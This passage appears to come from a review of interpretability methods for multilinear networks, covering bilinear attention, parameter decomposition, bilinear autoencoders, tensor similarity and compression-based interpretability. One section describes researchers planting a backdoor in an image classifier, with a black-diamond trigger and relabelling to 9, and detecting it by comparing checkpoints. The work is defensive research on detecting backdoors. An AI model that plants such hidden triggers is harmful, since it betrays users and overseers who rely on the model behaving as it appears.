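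Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, tested a replacement. Bilinear attention computes two sets of scores, with separate query matrices Q₁ and Q₂ and key matrices K₁ and K₂, and multiplies them entry by entry:

(xQ₁K₁ᵀxᵀ) ⊙ (xQ₂K₂ᵀxᵀ)

Each row of x is the vector for one position. The result replaces the softmax weights, so the weights can be negative and need not add up to 1.

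Riggs trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, covering every combination of SwiGLU or bilinear layers with softmax or bilinear attention. He compared how much data each needed to reach a loss of 3.0. Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers made almost no difference. The fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data than the standard one because of its bilinear attention.

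He estimates that bilinear attention is truly somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax attention, because each had an advantage in the comparison. The second set of queries and keys gives the models with bilinear attention 10% more parameters. He tried another attention design with extra matrices as a fairer baseline, but it performed so badly that he suspected a bug or poor settings. Softmax attention had the advantage that he started from a public training script other people had tuned for it.

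The experiments also don't settle which kind of attention is faster. Softmax attention ran much faster in Riggs's experiments because it has specially optimised code, but he compared the two as if every training step took the same time. In principle, bilinear attention should be faster on long texts. For a text of n positions and query vectors of length d, ordinary attention takes time proportional to n²d. Riggs shows that the bilinear version can be rearranged to take time proportional to nd³, which is less once n exceeds d². With d = 128, that happens at about 16,000 positions (Riggs mistakenly writes 1,600). On texts longer than d² positions, bilinear attention is also less expressive, because its table of attention weights can have a rank of at most d², while softmax has no such limit.

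Riggs's models are also not quite tensor networks, because his normalisation of the queries and keys is not polynomial. Removing that step might reduce accuracy further or make training less stable, but he has not tested this.

It is also unclear how the gap changes with model size. In earlier runs at the size of GPT-2 small, the bilinear variants did much worse than the standard model. That could mean they improve faster as models grow, but Riggs thinks it more likely that the script's settings suit softmax attention best at the smaller size. He has not run a scaling study, and he doubts that anyone would use the architecture for a frontier model if it scaled much worse, for example by 50%.

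## How does this compare with taking apart an ordinary network?

ODT only works on a χ-net, so it cannot be used to explain an ordinary network that has already been trained. Parameter decomposition instead keeps the network's architecture and splits its weights into simpler parts. It applies to any architecture, but it finds the parts through an optimisation that can go wrong, and they reproduce the network only approximately.

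### Splitting ordinary weights

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues proposed the first such method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long vector and writes it as a sum of vectors of the same length, called components. One component might store the fact that the sky is blue, even if the weights involved are spread over several layers.

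There are infinitely many ways to write a vector as a sum, so APD trains the components to meet three conditions. They should add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible to process any one input, and each should be simple, meaning it uses few directions and few layers.

APD needs training inputs because of the second condition. The component for the blue sky matters only when the input requires that fact, and the weights alone do not show which inputs require it. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the top few components and adjusts them until the output matches the original network's.

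APD recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models. But each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and the results depend heavily on choosing the right number of components to keep, which nobody knows in advance for a real model. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems with a method called SPD. It splits each weight matrix into pieces of rank one:

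W ≈ Σ꜀ u꜀v꜀ᵀ

Each piece reads the input along one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. The matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. A small trained network gives each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for the current input. SPD then multiplies each piece by a random number between its importance and 1, and penalises any change in the output. A second penalty pushes the importances towards zero.

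The random amounts help detect pieces that cancel each other out. Suppose two pieces add 3 and −3 to the same output. Removing both leaves that output unchanged, so a test that removes all the "unimportant" pieces together could miss them. Halving just one moves the output by 1.5, so SPD has to count both as important.

SPD was tested on toy models. The largest whole model decomposed so far is a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues took apart in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). Their method, VPD, adds an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination of cuts. To show why strict tests are needed, they describe a decomposition that is just a lookup table, with one component for each training input, built only to give the right output on that input. It would pass if the test always removed all the other components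 completely, but it fails when some of them may stay.

VPD split the model's 24 internal matrices into 38,912 pieces, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. About 10,000 pieces were used, and on average the model needed 205 of them at each position in a text. The pieces were readable enough to trace how the model closes brackets, and changing one piece by hand altered the emoticons the model predicted.

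The approximation is rough, though. The original model had a loss of 2.71, and all the pieces together had 2.72. With only the pieces that had an importance above zero, the loss was 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. If the adversary searches for long enough, it can also still find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal wrecks the output. The cuts it found changed the model's predictions by 0.83 after 20 steps and by 40 after 320 steps, as measured by KL divergence. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can add up tiny amounts of noise from many unused pieces, but they do not know how much robustness is enough.

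### ODT and VPD side by side

| | ODT on a χ-net | VPD on an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Data | None after training | Training inputs throughout |
| Exactness | Exact until truncation; then a bound on the weight tensor's error | Pieces and a remainder add up exactly; the few important pieces give approximate outputs |
| Parts | Perpendicular directions, no more than the layer's width | Rank-one pieces, possibly more than the width, with few in use at once |
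| Connections between parts | Exact coefficients, but dense | Pass through activation functions |
| Model tested | Three layers of width 256, on images | Four layers, 67 million parameters, on text |

The kind of parts each method finds may matter as much as how exact the method is. For example, a layer might have two inputs and three outputs, where each output squares the input's projection onto a different one of three directions 120° apart. If real inputs use one direction at a time, a person would want to see all three. ODT's Gram matrix at the input is 1.5 times the identity, so ODT returns two equally ranked perpendicular directions, and neither has to match any of the three. A method that allows more pieces than dimensions could find all three. This case is probably common, since networks seem to represent more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition.

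A commenter in the online discussion of tensor similarity, a later method described below, makes a related complaint about ODT. ODT leaves fewer directions, but those in one layer still connect densely to those in the next. Rotating them could reduce the number of connections, but only to a limited extent, because the directions must stay perpendicular.

VPD splits the matrices but leaves the activation functions between them unchanged. Bushnaq and colleagues trace influence from piece to piece with gradients, which can be misleading, and they say that they have not yet explained the nonlinear computation itself. In a χ-net, by contrast, one can read exactly how two features combine from the entries of a core.

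### Autoencoders, ordinary and bilinear

Sparse autoencoders describe a network's activations, not its weights, which makes them easy to apply to existing models. Braun and colleagues list the usual complaints: the reconstructions have sizeable errors, different runs find different sets of features, and the method doesn't explain the features' geometry.

The evidence that VPD is better than activation methods is also mixed. Bushnaq and colleagues compared it with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a layer's output. VPD gave a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of active parts when each method used its usual training objective. VPD no longer led consistently when the objectives matched, although the transcoders did worse than VPD when tested on an objective they had not trained on.

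Some of the algebra behind χ-nets also applies to activations. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with quadratic features on the activations of the 0.8-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.5, an ordinary language model. A sparse autoencoder's feature is active when the activation vector x lies far enough along one direction. A bilinear autoencoder's feature is xᵀWx, so the eigenvectors of W describe the feature's shape without any data, just as they do for a bilinear layer. A feature with two eigenvectors can cover a circle, which a sparse autoencoder would have to split into several features.

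The autoencoder reconstructs the table of products xxᵀ instead of x. Because x and −x give the same table, the autoencoder cannot distinguish them.

They compared three kinds of feature: a single squared direction, a sparse mixture of squared directions, and an unrestricted quadratic. Reconstruction error fell in that order in every layer they tested. In layer 18, five dimensions were enough to describe most of the mixtures well. One feature responds to mentions of the USA, with a small cluster for each of the tokens in "U.S.".

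However, the features are not unique. Autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty agreed by 15–50% on individual features, and by more than 90% on the overall subspace when the penalties were similar. Dooms and colleagues leave to future work the test of whether removing features changes Qwen's behaviour. The algebra is exact only for the autoencoder, which is an approximation learned from Qwen's activations.

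### Comparing two networks from their weights

Exact algebra allows something that no method for ordinary networks offers: a comparison of two networks over a whole distribution of inputs, without running either of them. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call their measure tensor similarity. For networks with weight tensors A and B, it is

sim(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ₘ / (‖A‖ₘ ‖B‖ₘ)

This is the cosine of the angle between the two tensors, and it ranges from −1 to 1. The subscript m stands for a metric, which sets how much each direction counts. The calculation reuses ODT's Gram recursion, but it works from the input up and uses a core from each network at every step.

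With the right metric, ⟨A, B⟩ₘ equals the average dot product of the two networks' outputs over inputs drawn from a standard normal (Gaussian) distribution. For two quadratic outputs with symmetric matrices A and B, the average is

E[(xᵀAx)(xᵀBx)] = 2 tr(AB) + tr(A) tr(B)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Take the outputs x₁² and x₂². Their matrices have no nonzero entries in common, so an ordinary cosine would be 0. But neither output is ever negative, so they do agree to some extent. The formula gives 1 for the pair and 3 for each output with itself, which makes the similarity ⅓.

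The central theorem is that the similarity is 1 exactly when one network's function is a positive multiple of the other's. The theorem depends on symmetrising each tensor over all its input indices, which is easy for the two indices of a single bilinear layer. But the eight input indices of a three-layer network can be ordered in 40,320 ways, and averaging over them would destroy the tree that makes the calculation possible. The paper's appendix therefore symmetrises each layer separately and treats this as enough to compare networks with the same tree.

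As with ODT, making the cores symmetric is not always enough. Suppose one network computes x₁² and x₂² in its first layer and multiplies them in its second, while another computes x₁x₂ and then squares it. Both compute x₁²x₂², but their symmetric cores have no nonzero entries in common, so the layer-by-layer recursion gives a similarity of 0 for two identical functions. A similarity of 1 still guarantees the same function up to scale, but networks with a low similarity may also compute the same function.

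The two networks also differ in the norm that ODT divides among its directions. The squared norm of the tensor is ½ for the first network and ¼ for the second, but the part that determines the output has a squared norm of ⅙ in both. The norm that ODT divides therefore depends on how a network computes its function.

### A planted backdoor

The main image tests avoid this difficulty because they use one bilinear layer. In one, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off. They trained a classifier on SVHN, then added a small black diamond to the corner of 10% of the images, labelled all of those images 9, and continued training. The trigger worked 96% of the time, and accuracy on clean test images was still 81%.

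They then compared checkpoints (saved copies of the network) from before and after the change. The score is the average similarity within each period minus the average similarity between the two periods, so a higher score means a sharper break.

| Measure | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Raw weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit 9 only | 0.43 |
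| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

Tensor similarity did better than the other measures that do not require knowing the trigger. But the test needs a checkpoint from before the attack, so it cannot be used on a single network of unknown origin. A break shows only that the function changed, which harmless further training can also cause. In their online summary, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues admit that choosing the digit 9 in advance would be cheating. They suggest finding the affected class by computing which parameters are responsible. This would point mostly to 9, though the digit 4 also changed.

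Real inputs are not Gaussian, which can make tensor similarity a less reliable guide to how similar real outputs are. In a separate test on lists of four numbers, the two correlated above 0.9 for eight of nine input distributions. The correlation was 0.61 for the ninth, in which the last number was always −10. Many weights had no effect on the answer for those lists, but tensor similarity still counted them.

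For language, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with bilinear attention, no feed-forward layers and about 2.9 million parameters, and compared 101 checkpoints. Tensor similarity showed several distinct periods with sharp transitions between them, while the other measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. They did not investigate what had changed at those transitions, so the periods could reflect new abilities or changes that never matter on real text.

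A reader raised this second possibility in the online discussion, suggesting that for a language model, much of the measured difference could come from behaviour on random strings. The reply was that detecting such differences is an advantage, and that anyone who disagrees can choose a metric based on their dataset. Choosing such a metric would make the measure more relevant, but the measure would then depend on data.

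### "But leading models aren't multilinear"

All of this depends on an architecture that leading models do not use. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work, and say it will matter most if multilinear models turn out to perform worse.

The architecture also hasn't made interpretation easy. Riggs, a co-author of the tensor similarity paper who supports the approach, wrote in 2026 that he could not yet interpret a tensor transformer (one with bilinear layers and bilinear attention), even at the size of GPT-2 small, about 124 million parameters. He was also finding a language task and some toy algorithmic tasks very hard. Even with exact access to every interaction, most of the work evidently remains, because someone still has to describe those interactions in a way a person can follow.

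Supporters answer that multilinear models are useful as test beds. Riggs argues that a researcher who can't explain a tensor transformer is at least confused about something easy to analyse. He also expects findings to carry over to the similar SwiGLU feed-forward layers of current language models, though he expects bigger differences in attention. That seems reasonable for the feed-forward layers, but nobody has yet shown that a finding from a tensor transformer holds in a leading model.

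Riggs also answers that models other than frontier models matter. A multilinear model could do a single job where people need to know how it works, such as helping to run an electric grid, or it could help biologists learn what it has discovered about genes. Being somewhat more expensive to train would matter less for these uses. But this argument also depends on someone first interpreting a useful model, which Riggs says should be the priority.

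### Interpretation as a shorter description

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) put these approaches into one framework in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They describe interpretation as rewriting a model into simpler parts that still do the same thing, and prefer the rewriting with the shortest total description. Methods differ in how closely the rewritten model has to match the original. A transcoder has to match each layer separately, while other methods have to match only the output of the whole model. A model designed to be interpretable from the start, such as a χ-net, doesn't explain any earlier model.

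The total is the number of bits needed to write down the components and their wiring, plus the number needed to explain the components to a person. In the paper's example, a small classifier takes 2,096 bits as a single matrix of 256 weights. Splitting it into separate paths for animals and colours leaves 200 weights. The wiring then takes more bits to describe, but the total falls to 1,744.

Gauderis and colleagues prove that this total is an upper bound on the length of the shortest possible explanation. They also prove that a more compact rewriting lowers the total or leaves it unchanged exactly when it shortens the model's description by at least as much as it lengthens the explanation. This second result follows almost directly from the definition. The third result is that compression always improves the total if the code gives shorter descriptions to models that are easier to explain.

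No theorem shows that such a code exists. The hope that one does rests on what they call explanatory optimism, the conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. Their proofs do not depend on this conjecture, but using compression as a stand-in for understanding does. Compression can be computed from the model, while understanding depends on the person reading the explanation, and the paper does not measure it.
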